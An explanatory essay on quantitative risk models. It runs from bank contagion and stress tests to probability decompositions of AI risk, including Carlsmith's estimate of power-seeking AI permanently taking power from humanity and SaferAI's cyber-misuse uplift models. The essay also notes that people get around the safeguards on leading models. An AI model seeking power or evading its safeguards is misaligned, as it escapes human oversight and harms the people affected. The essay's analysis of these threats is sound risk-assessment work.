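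Greed doesn't fully explain why the models understated losses. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, note that more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so sellers cannot simply have picked the most generous one. The agencies could all have been generous, though, because they were competing for the same customers. Benmelech and Dlugosz put more blame on models that neglected how a weak economy makes many borrowers default at once than on sellers shopping for ratings. Banks also kept many of the senior tranches. A bank that knew its AAA securities were bad would presumably have sold them, although a trader expecting a year-end bonus might have kept them anyway.

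LTCM is a useful comparison because its partners earned fees for taking risks but also lost heavily when the fund failed. They had a strong reason to want an accurate model, and their model was still wrong.

MacKenzie and Spears found that the trading desks that used the copula every day lost money but survived, which contradicts part of the story that it "killed Wall Street." The ruinous losses were on mortgage CDOs, which other departments often handled and whose risk many buyers relied on rating agencies to assess. A senior figure at a firm that managed these securities gave MacKenzie and Spears a blank stare when they asked which correlation model it used.

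The models had real faults, and incentives explain why so few people fixed the ones they knew about. The faults and the incentives are hard to separate because correcting the mathematics would have cost money. Coval and colleagues suggest treating the default probabilities and correlations as uncertain. Any competent modeller could have done this in 2006, but it would have meant far fewer AAA ratings, and the rating agency Moody's got 44% of its revenue that year from rating these securities.

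## Does modelling the links between banks capture financial contagion?

Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause losses at others. The risk models that banks used before 2007 covered one bank at a time and left out these losses. Network models include many banks and trace losses from each failed bank to its lenders. They are a good test of whether adding links to a risk model is enough to make it show cascades.

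### How a default passes from one bank to the next

A bank's assets are what it owns, mostly loans to households, companies and other banks. Its liabilities are what it owes to depositors and other banks. The difference is its capital, and the bank fails if its losses exceed that.

Suppose three banks each have assets of $100 million:

- Bank A has lent everything to homeowners. It owes $40 million to depositors and $50 million to bank B, so its capital is $10 million.
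- Bank B has lent $50 million to companies and $50 million to A. It owes $46 million to depositors and $46 million to bank C, so its capital is $8 million.
- Bank C has lent $54 million to companies and $46 million to B. It owes $95 million to depositors, so its capital is $5 million.

Some homeowners default, and A loses $28 million. It now has $72 million to pay debts of $90 million, so if it pays every creditor the same share, each gets 80% of what it is owed. B gets back $40 million of the $50 million A owes it. This $10 million loss is more than B's capital, so B fails too, with $90 million to pay debts of $92 million. C loses only $1 million and survives. The total loss is still $28 million, because the model only determines who bears the original loss.

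The outcome depends heavily on who gets paid first:

| Rule when a bank fails | B's loss | C's loss | Banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors and banks share the loss equally | $10 million | $1 million | A, B |
| Depositors get paid first | $18 million | $10 million | A, B, C |
| Other banks get nothing back | $50 million | $46 million | A, B, C |

The last rule is less extreme than it sounds, because a bankruptcy can freeze payments and a bank that needs its money today may not be able to wait.

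### Contagion that is rare but very wide

Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, modelled a large system of such banks, randomly linked. In the basic version, all banks are the same size and each spreads its lending evenly over its borrowers. As *Contagion in financial systems* (2017) notes, Gai and Kapadia also assumed that lenders get nothing back from a failed bank. A lender therefore fails if its capital is smaller than its loan to the failed bank.

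For example, suppose a bank's loans to other banks equal 20% of its assets and its capital equals 4%. If it lends equally to four banks, each loan is 5% of its assets, and one default makes it insolvent. If it lends equally to ten, each loan is 2%, and it takes three defaults to make it insolvent.

Spreading loans more widely therefore stops most failures from going further. But it also gives each failed bank more lenders. If enough banks fail, the others will each have several bad loans at once, and many will fail together. Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile", because contagion is unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it happens. According to *Systemic Risk* (2019), a review of network models, most of the system then fails.

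Gai and Kapadia concluded that the financial system's survival of fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future. If only one shock in 100 causes contagion, for example, a system has an 82% chance of getting through 20 shocks without contagion.

In real banking networks, a few very large banks have many links, while many small banks have few. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes simulations in which networks like this withstood the failure of a randomly chosen bank better than Gai and Kapadia's networks did, but were worse at withstanding the failure of the most connected banks. A modeller who picks the first bank to fail at random would therefore find such a system stable and could miss this weakness.

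### Safe banks in a fragile system

Making each bank safer can make the system more fragile. Haldane, of the Bank of England, and the zoologist Robert May showed this with a toy example in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). There are N banks and N unrelated kinds of asset, and each kind has a probability ε of losing enough value to sink a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different kind, the probability that they all fail is ε^N. If every bank holds the same mix of all N, they survive or fail together, with probability (Nε)^N/N!. With five banks and an ε of 10%, this gives:

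| | Each bank holds one kind of asset | All banks hold the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 10% | 0.026% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 0.026% |

Holding the same mix makes each bank almost 400 times safer but makes the failure of all five 26 times as likely. A supervisor who examines banks one at a time would see only the improvement. Haldane and May suggest that supervisors should set each bank's capital according to the damage its failure would do to the rest of the system, which would require large, well-connected banks to hold more.

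Specialising causes far more failures overall, which weakens the example's case against holding the same mix. If the harm from fewer than five failures is proportional to their number, holding the same mix is worse only if losing all five banks at once is about 2,000 times as bad as losing one. That is possible if people can't get at their money or borrow anywhere, but the example doesn't show it. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* reports that the physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on toy models that nobody had checked against data, and compared it to flying in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a jumbo jet.

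### Links that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Economists had disagreed for years about whether dense links between banks make a system safer. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that whether they do depends on the size of the shock.

In the model, each of n banks lends the same total amount to the other banks and borrows that same amount from them. Each bank normally earns a from its investments and owes v to depositors and other outsiders, who are paid before other banks. Each bank therefore has a − v to spare, and the system has n(a − v). One bank then earns less than usual. If the shortfall is below n(a − v), the safest network is one in which every bank lends to every other, because this spreads the losses thinly enough for the other banks to absorb them. If the shortfall is above n(a − v), that network is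 one of the two most fragile, and every bank fails.

Suppose there are ten banks, each of which earns $50 million and owes outsiders $48 million. The threshold is then $20 million. As long as the loans between banks are large enough to pass on the losses, the number of failures is:

| Network of ten banks | Shock of $15 million | Shock of $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, in which each bank lends only to the next | 7 | 10 |
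| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

The fully linked network looks best when tested with a $15 million shock, but the separate groups look best at $25 million, so no single score for how connected a system is can measure its safety. The exact threshold comes from a simplified model in which banks are identical and get nothing for long-term investments they sell early. But the general point, that a network can share out a loss only while someone in it has capital to spare, holds much more widely.

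### How little the loans between banks may add

The models so far show that contagion through loans is possible. In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (2013; journal version 2015), Glasserman and Young examined how much such contagion adds to expected losses. They compared a network of banks with the same banks without any links, holding safe assets or debts of equal net value in place of the loans. Using 2011 data on large European banks, they found that the links add at most 1.75% to expected losses, regardless of who has lent to whom, provided that each bank has at most a 1% chance of failing because of its own losses.

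The limit is so low because banks owe most of their debts to people outside the financial system, who absorb much of the loss. Glasserman and Young estimated that no bank owed more than 43% of its debts to other financial firms. A failed bank can pass on to them at most 43 cents of each dollar it cannot pay, the next bank at most 43% of that, and so on. This is the simple cascade formula with an R of 0.43, so each dollar of shortfall becomes at most 1/(1 − 0.43), or $1.75, when the write-downs at every bank are added up. Multiplying this by the 1% chance of failure gives the limit of 1.75%. If bankruptcy destroys another 50 cents for each dollar of shortfall, R rises to 0.645 and the limit to 4.2%.

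The average large bank owed only about 15% of its debts to other financial firms. In the three-bank example, A owed more than half of its debts to B. If A had owed B only 15% of its debts, B would have lost $2.7 million and survived.

However, the 1.75% is an average over good times and bad, and in a deep recession the probability of failure could be much higher than 1%. If it were 20%, the links could add up to 35% by the same formula. The proof also assumes that large shocks become rare quickly, as they do under a bell curve, so it does not cover power laws. Acemoglu and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young's model leaves out outside creditors who get paid first, and that this effectively limits the size of the shocks and so the contagion. Glasserman and Young point out that banks, companies and individuals all hold bank debt and deposits, so it is hard to rank creditors by type.

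Even so, simulations by other researchers have also produced little contagion from loan losses alone. Glasserman and Young conclude that large losses from contagion require other channels, such as fire sales, withdrawn funding and lost confidence.

### Fire sales, withdrawn funding and lost confidence

A fire sale is a forced sale at whatever price buyers will pay. Suppose a fourth bank, D, has no dealings with A, B or C, but holds $100 million of the same kind of mortgages as A and has capital of $4 million. If A's failure puts so many mortgages on the market that their price falls by 5%, D loses $5 million and fails as well, even though a map of loans between banks shows no link between A and D. Haldane and May note that losses on loans shrink as more lenders share them, while fire sales do more damage as more banks fail, because each failure adds to the selling.

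To model this, an analyst needs to know what every large investor holds, including funds that are not banks, and how far a given amount of selling would push down the price. The price drop depends on who is willing to buy at the time, and records from calm markets contain little evidence about who will buy in a panic.

A bank can also fail because its lenders stop lending. Many banks borrow for short periods and count on renewing the loans. If one lender refuses to renew, its borrowers run short of cash and may call in their own loans. Haldane and May write that many people consider this withdrawal of lending the most important feature of the 2007–2009 crisis. It spreads from lender to borrower, whereas losses from default spread from borrower to lender, so a modeller with complete data on the loans could still trace the contagion in the wrong direction. The withdrawal is hard to predict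 because each lender's decision depends on what it expects the other lenders to do. The network of loans also changes during the crisis as loans disappear.

Lost confidence can cause losses before anybody misses a payment. When investors begin to doubt a bank, the market value of its debt falls, and other banks that hold the debt have to record a loss. Investors may then doubt those banks too. Glasserman and Young cite a Basel Committee estimate that, of the losses related to trading partners' ability to pay, about two-thirds came from falling market values and only a third from actual defaults. They add this channel to their model by letting a bank's debt lose value once the bank's assets fall to within some margin of what it owes. But the margin represents how nervous investors are, which isn't recorded on any balance sheet and can change overnight.

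All three are forms of endogenous risk. An analyst who had modelled every loan between banks in 2007 could still have concluded that the system was safe, because the model's R would have counted only the failures that spread through unpaid loans.

### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a bad scenario, such as a fall in house prices. Unlike Value at Risk, it can cover events worse than any in the recent data, and it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the scenario is. American supervisors tested the 19 largest banking groups in early 2009, and many observers credit the test with restoring confidence. The Treasury also helped by standing ready to supply capital to any group that failed the test and could not raise it elsewhere.

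An earlier stress test had failed to detect the risk that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would become insolvent. The two companies, which had a public mission to support American housing finance, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. From 2002 their supervisor required them to hold enough capital to survive a simulated ten-year housing slump. Prominent economists concluded that companies meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies passed comfortably every quarter until mid-2008. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent, and the rescue eventually cost $187.5 billion.

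*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructs the part of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, their main business. Defaults in the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted. The supervisor had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending standards changed. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

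The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% in the test and 18% in reality, and in the test they rose for the first two and a half years. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the original model the true path of house prices and interest rates, it predicted that about 0.5% of mortgages would default within two years, when the actual figure reached 2.5% in 2008. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly halved the errors after 2006. With added data such as borrowers' credit scores, the re-estimated model would have revealed a capital shortage a year earlier than the original. With the true fall in house prices as well, it would have done so by the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

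Much of the problem was wrong numbers, which better data could have corrected. The law required the supervisor to publish the whole model, which made it transparent but cumbersome to change. The test's structure was also flawed. It covered only mortgages the companies already had, while those that contributed most to their failure dated from 2007 and 2008. It also took house prices as given, although two companies behind $5.2 trillion of mortgages could presumably have pushed prices down by cutting back.

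Frame and colleagues think a stress test can be well designed even if its scenario is milder than the eventual crisis. A supervisor could require enough capital to survive any crisis, but the cost might exceed the benefit.

### Testing the whole system at once

Most stress tests examine firms separately or within one sector, so they cannot show what happens when banks, insurers and funds all react to the same shock. In 2023 the Bank of England launched what it describes as the world's first exercise to test this with the firms themselves. It asked around 50 firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock lasting two weeks, then returned to them over several rounds to explore how each firm's response would affect the others (Bank of England, 2024).

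The firms' responses made the shock worse. Many funds expected to raise cash through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds, but the banks said they would lend less than the funds were counting on. A risk manager at one of those funds could have carefully modelled the fund's own cash needs and still been wrong, by counting on a loan that the bank did not intend to make.

The market for British government bonds held up, partly because some pension-related funds had built up larger reserves after a crisis in 2022. But during the exercise those funds rebuilt their reserves by asking pension schemes for money, and some schemes raised it by selling corporate bonds. The corporate bond market then seized up because investors wanted to sell much faster than anybody was willing to buy. Making one market safer had moved some of the selling to another, which a test of government bonds alone would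 have missed.

The Bank says different starting positions or a different shock would have changed the exercise's results. The exercise also relies on firms to say what they would do in a crisis, and people under real pressure may act differently. But without the firms' answers, modellers would have to guess at their behaviour altogether.

A second Bank of England exercise, launched in December 2025, covers private markets, where funds buy companies and lend to them outside the public stock and bond markets. It has two rounds so that the Bank can account for how firms affect one another, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025). In June 2026 the Bank asked 46 firms to work through a hypothetical five-year global recession in which share prices fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the British economy shrinks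 by 4%, according to Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). The Bank plans to publish its final report in early 2027.

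## How do quantitative AI risk models reach a number?

Bank supervisors can study past crises, but there are no past AI catastrophes to study. Researchers who estimate the probability of one mostly use probability decomposition. They split the outcome into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates, usually by multiplying them.

### The reactor study of 1975

The method comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail catastrophically.

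A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. The branches meet at AND gates, where every cause has to occur, and at OR gates, where any one of them is enough. An event tree starts from a trigger and works forwards. For example, if a pan catches fire, the smoke alarm may or may not sound, and if it sounds, somebody may or may not be home to hear it. If the alarm fails 10% of the time and the house is empty 20% of the time, the fire burns unchecked 28% of the time.

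Engineers can use these trees to estimate the probability of a very rare event from the frequency of common ones. Meltdowns were almost unknown in 1975, but pumps and valves failed regularly, and plants recorded these failures. The study's team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a reactor would have a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation. The summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

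In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the trees but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results and that its summary described the rest of the study poorly. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident roughly fit that finding. So the study was useful as a ranking of dangers even though its headline number was doubtful, and after the accident regulators took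 much more interest in the method.

AI risk modellers use the same trees but lack the records. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a modern AI system cannot be divided this way. Modellers therefore have to rely largely on expert judgement for the probabilities.

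### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the best-known decomposition of the risk of losing control of AI. It estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that are highly capable, can plan, and understand the world well enough to see how they could gain power. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

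| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
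| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%, and in 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10%. AI has advanced quickly since then, and the 65% for the first premise now looks low. Setting the first two premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives a product of 9.9%.

None of the six probabilities comes from a record of similar events, because no such record exists. Reviewers who gave their own probabilities for the same premises reached overall estimates from far below 1% to more than 75%. Because the model splits the risk into premises, two people who reach 1% and 50% can compare their probabilities for each premise and may find that they differ mainly about the third.

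In 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program in which modellers draw quantities as linked boxes. Users can replace Carlsmith's estimates with other people's, or enter a range instead of a single figure, and see how the answer changes. This makes disagreement and uncertainty much easier to explore, but it adds no new evidence about the premises.

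### Turning a cyberattack into a number

Models of misuse have more to work with, because people already commit crimes and some of those crimes leave records. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has developed a six-step method for estimating uplift, which is the increase in risk that comes from giving somebody access to an AI system, compared with a baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks. (Other papers, including the companion, cite this cyber report as Barrett et al.)

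The modellers began by choosing threat models, which describe who could cause a harm, by which steps and against which target. Five levels of attacker, sixteen kinds of target and seven kinds of attack made 560 combinations. The modellers narrowed these down to nine, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that had been common, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference.

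For each scenario they then estimate four factors:

Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The number of attackers and the number of attempts are separate because AI could bring in new criminals who previously lacked the skill, and could also let existing ones work faster.

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the modellers use a public catalogue of attackers' tactics to list the stages it has to get through. They estimate the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before, then multiply these chances together. Where an attacker has several ways through a stage, the modellers use an OR gate, which counts the stage as passed if any one of those ways works.

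The next step is to estimate the baseline. The cyber report's example is ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand money. To estimate the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 criminal affiliates rent ransomware from its developers, and that 200 of these are skilled groups of about ten people. They also assumed that 40% of these groups are interested in firms of this size, that 40% of those steal data as well as lock it, and that 29% of those break in the way the scenario describes, which leaves about ten groups.

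Three methods gave different estimates of how many attacks a group attempts each year: 150 based on its working capacity, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the income it needs to stay together. The model uses 200, which gives most weight to the capacity estimate. The estimates based on past successes and income already assume that about 10% of attacks succeed, so they are less independent of the rest of the model than they look.

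| Baseline factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Total attempts per year | 75 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

At a 10% success rate, the middle column gives 200 successful attacks a year. If each did a hypothetical $1 million of damage, the baseline risk would be $200 million a year. The success rate is also a rough estimate, so the baseline is uncertain even before the model accounts for AI. An attack can fail at any of nine stages, and multiplying the most likely probabilities of success at each stage, which range from 50% to 90%, gives about 6%.

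To test the review process, the modellers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all of them. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, though a plausible but wrong figure would presumably be harder to spot.

### From test scores to real crimes

To estimate uplift, the modellers need to connect an AI system's test performance to what a criminal could do with it. They considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems, and used two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

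No formula converts a benchmark score into a crime rate, so the modellers asked experts. In a typical question, the expert imagines an AI system that can reliably solve a particular task but nothing harder, and estimates how likely a criminal group using it would be to get through a given stage of the attack. The experts answered for five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the modellers can fill in the values between them. Anyone who later tests a new AI system can use its score to read off a risk estimate without asking the experts again.

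Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert made about 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, giving a best guess, a low value, a high value and a statement of confidence for each. They first worked alone, then discussed their answers in a workshop run by experienced forecasters and revised them. The exercise was demanding, and some answers suggest lapses in attention. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

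The process takes weeks or months per scenario, so the nine humans did only one. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The last step combines everything by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure. (For simplicity, the modellers use distributions that cannot exceed a fixed limit, and set the leak term, a probability for causes that the model does not list, to zero.)

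Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert makes a large difference. Suppose one expert gives 90% for each of three stages and another gives 10%. Multiplying the stages gives 73% for the first expert and 0.1% for the second, an average of about 36%. Averaging their answers at each stage first would give 50% per stage and 12.5% overall. Neither result is obviously right, but the first method preserves each expert's overall view.

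Other researchers measure cost instead of probability. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and others, who used more than 12,000 real incidents to find the most expensive stages of an attack and then estimated how much AI reduces the cost of those stages. This is a simpler way to express uplift, but it is not enough on its own to estimate the expected damage.

### What the cyber models found

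Murray and colleagues ran each cyber model for AI as capable as the best public systems of October 2025, and again for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the second set of results is probably closer to the present.

Estimated risk with the AI of 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was generally higher still with the hypothetical system. The modellers had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so this result is less surprising than it may seem. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more. None of the four factors explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, though the number of attempts was never the largest contributor.

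The largest estimated uplift from the AI of 2025 was in email fraud by amateurs. This is plausible because language models write convincing emails, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. The simulated experts had to guess how good a system would be at fraud from how well it solved hacking puzzles.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the models implied that AI *reduced* the risk. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall, however, comes from how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method calculates the mean as

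(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline range runs from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. A simulated expert that predicts no effect from AI may keep 10 as the most likely value but narrow the range to 5 to 15, which lowers the mean to 10. The model then shows a 26% drop in risk from this factor alone, although the most likely value has not changed. Murray and colleagues found this kind of narrowing in several scenarios.

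Human and simulated experts can be compared directly only on ransomware against smaller companies. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts often gave lower estimates, by up to 70%, for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The model multiplies these factors, so halving three of them cuts the total to an eighth. In the full model, the humans' estimate of uplift was sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimate.

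It isn't clear which group to believe. The humans' average was higher than three-quarters of their sampled results, so a minority of very high estimates determined it. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which makes little sense because the question says that the system can also solve all the easier tasks. In an earlier test, they gave similar answers whichever of the two benchmarks the modellers used, but that consistency doesn't show that their answers were accurate.

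Two other assumptions push the estimates up. Attackers in the models have unrestricted access to an AI system without safeguards, and defenders do not improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption by pointing out that people still get around the safeguards on leading models, and the second by arguing that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster than defenders.

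The modellers do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, and say nobody should read the results as a forecast. They think the models can still help with relative questions, such as which defences to improve first, much as WASH-1400 helped with small leaks. This seems reasonable for the ransomware scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because eight of the nine rest on simulated experts, whose way of stating uncertainty can turn an estimate of no effect into a decrease.

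The best argument for publishing the numbers anyway is that people can check them. If a model implies ten times as much damage and real damage hardly changes, the model is wrong somewhere. According to Murray and colleagues, one of the ransomware models predicts that once AI systems solve all of BountyBench, attacks per group will rise by enough that security firms should notice. A warning that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is much harder to refute.

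### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, consider precise probabilities for unprecedented events spurious, so they ask assessors only to choose from broad bands. Assessors pick one of six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and one of nine likelihood levels, from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

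Wisakanto and colleagues' method is also much broader than SaferAI's. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a long list of an AI system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than choosing a few attacks. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else fixed, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider harm from an AI system's failures at useful tasks as well as from its success at dangerous ones.

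Assessors then write out a chain of events for each danger and estimate its steps. In the simplest version,

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

A more thorough assessment can add "propagation operators", Wisakanto and colleagues' term for ways a harm can spread or grow, such as many hospitals relying on the same faulty system. The operators prompt assessors to think about cascades, but in most cases an assessor still has to judge how much each one adds.

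SaferAI's method averages experts' estimates, whereas this one takes the highest estimate that remains after assessors who disagree have explained their reasoning and had a chance to revise their answers. The report card likewise shows the highest risk level among all the scenarios for each group of items. Using the highest value prevents an average from hiding a serious danger. It also means that a larger or more imaginative team can make a system look riskier but not safer.

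Taking the maximum can also understate risk. Suppose assessors find 100 separate ways for a system to cause the same disaster, each with a chance of one in 1,000. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10%, but the report card shows the risk level for one in 1,000. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

The tool is a spreadsheet. Its 2025 version was an early one that users had only begun to test, so there are no results to compare with SaferAI's. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the risk levels are imprecise and may not be perfectly reproducible, and that decision-makers should treat them as one source of evidence among several. They also think an assessor's honesty and independence matter a great deal, which is a fair worry if the assessor works for the company that built the system.

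### A network for setting limits

In their September 2026 paper on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's scenarios with an approach that some of them proposed earlier. This earlier approach uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether the risk from an AI system has crossed a limit that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

This example uses invented numbers to show how such a network might work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can find serious software flaws on its own. A system with this ability passes a certain test 90% of the time, and a system without it passes 20% of the time. If the new system passes, the probability that it has the ability rises from 30% to 66%. Suppose also that a major attack has a 10% chance of happening within a year if the system has the ability, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The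 estimated probability of an attack therefore rises from 4.4% to 7.3% when the system passes. A regulator with a limit of 5% would have a reason to act. If better defences halved the chance of an attack, the figure would fall to 3.6%, below the limit.

SaferAI's models are also formally Bayesian networks, so the two approaches differ mainly in what their networks contain. SaferAI follows one kind of attack in detail and calculates the damage. The threshold approach tries to represent the whole system that makes an attack likely, including the defenders, but leaves out the operational detail of particular attacks. That wider view is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it requires many estimates. If a box in the network has ten yes-or-no causes, a full table for it needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Hardly anyone could estimate them all from experience, so modellers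 have to simplify.

### What laws and companies ask for

The demand for these models comes partly from regulation. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced AI models to model and estimate risks using "state of the art" methods. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not say what the state of the art is, and that experts do not agree on it.

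California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, and to publish how they deal with them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks covering severe harms. Both laws define how large a harm must be to count, but neither sets a maximum probability for it, so a developer can comply without calculating how likely the harm is.

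The companies' own safety frameworks are mostly based on what an AI system can do. If a system passes a test for some dangerous skill, the company has to add certain safeguards before going further. This is easier to apply than a risk model and does not require guessing how many criminals there are. But, as Murray and colleagues argue, the frameworks do not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

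In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits risk by requiring that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers can estimate whether they meet this limit because they know a lot about how often parts fail.

Murray and colleagues suggest a way for AI regulators to do something similar. Regulators would set a limit on the total risk, work out what share of that total each modelled scenario represents, and require safeguards strong enough to keep each scenario within its share. But this only works if someone knows how much of the total the scenarios cover. The nine scenarios in the cyber report do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, and covering a much larger part would take many more models. Until then, a company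 that wants to follow the European Code has to choose among methods whose developers warn against relying on the exact numbers.

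## Do AI risk models cut off extreme losses and unlisted scenarios?

An AI risk model can leave out catastrophes by underestimating how bad an attack it includes might get, or by omitting an attack altogether. SaferAI's cyber models do some of both, as the researchers who built them acknowledge in their lists of limitations.

### An average that leaves out the worst attacks

Murray and colleagues' models put an upper limit on some quantities that have no natural one, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. They fit each expert's answers to a PERT distribution, a smooth hump between a lowest and a highest value that peaks at the most likely one. They chose it partly because it rules out impossible values. They mention the log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit, as an alternative for costs, but leave it out to keep the models simple.

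The PERT distribution describes an expert's uncertainty about the *average* attack, so its upper limit does not cap the loss from any single attack. Similarly, you could be fairly sure that a city averages between two and three millimetres of rain a day, even though some days are dry and others bring floods. Putting limits on the average does no harm as long as the true average lies between them.

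If experts base their estimate of the average loss on ordinary cases, the error comes earlier. Suppose losses per attack follow a Pareto distribution, a fat-tailed curve, with a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1.2. The chance that an attack costs more than x million dollars is x^(−1.2), and attacks above x contribute a share x^(−0.2) of the expected loss. About 97% of attacks cost less than $20 million, but the other 3% account for about 55% of the expected loss. The true average is $6 million. An expert who considers only attacks below $20 million would estimate $2.8 million, and one who gives the median loss would say $1.8 million.

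Even careful experts can make this mistake, because someone who has worked on 25 such attacks has an even chance of never having seen one above $20 million.

| Exponent | Attacks above $20 million | Their share of expected loss | True average | Average of attacks below $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.7% | 74% | $11.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 1.2 | 2.7% | 55% | $6.0 million | $2.8 million |
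| 1.5 | 1.1% | 22% | $3.0 million | $2.4 million |
| 2 | 0.25% | 5% | $2.0 million | $1.9 million |

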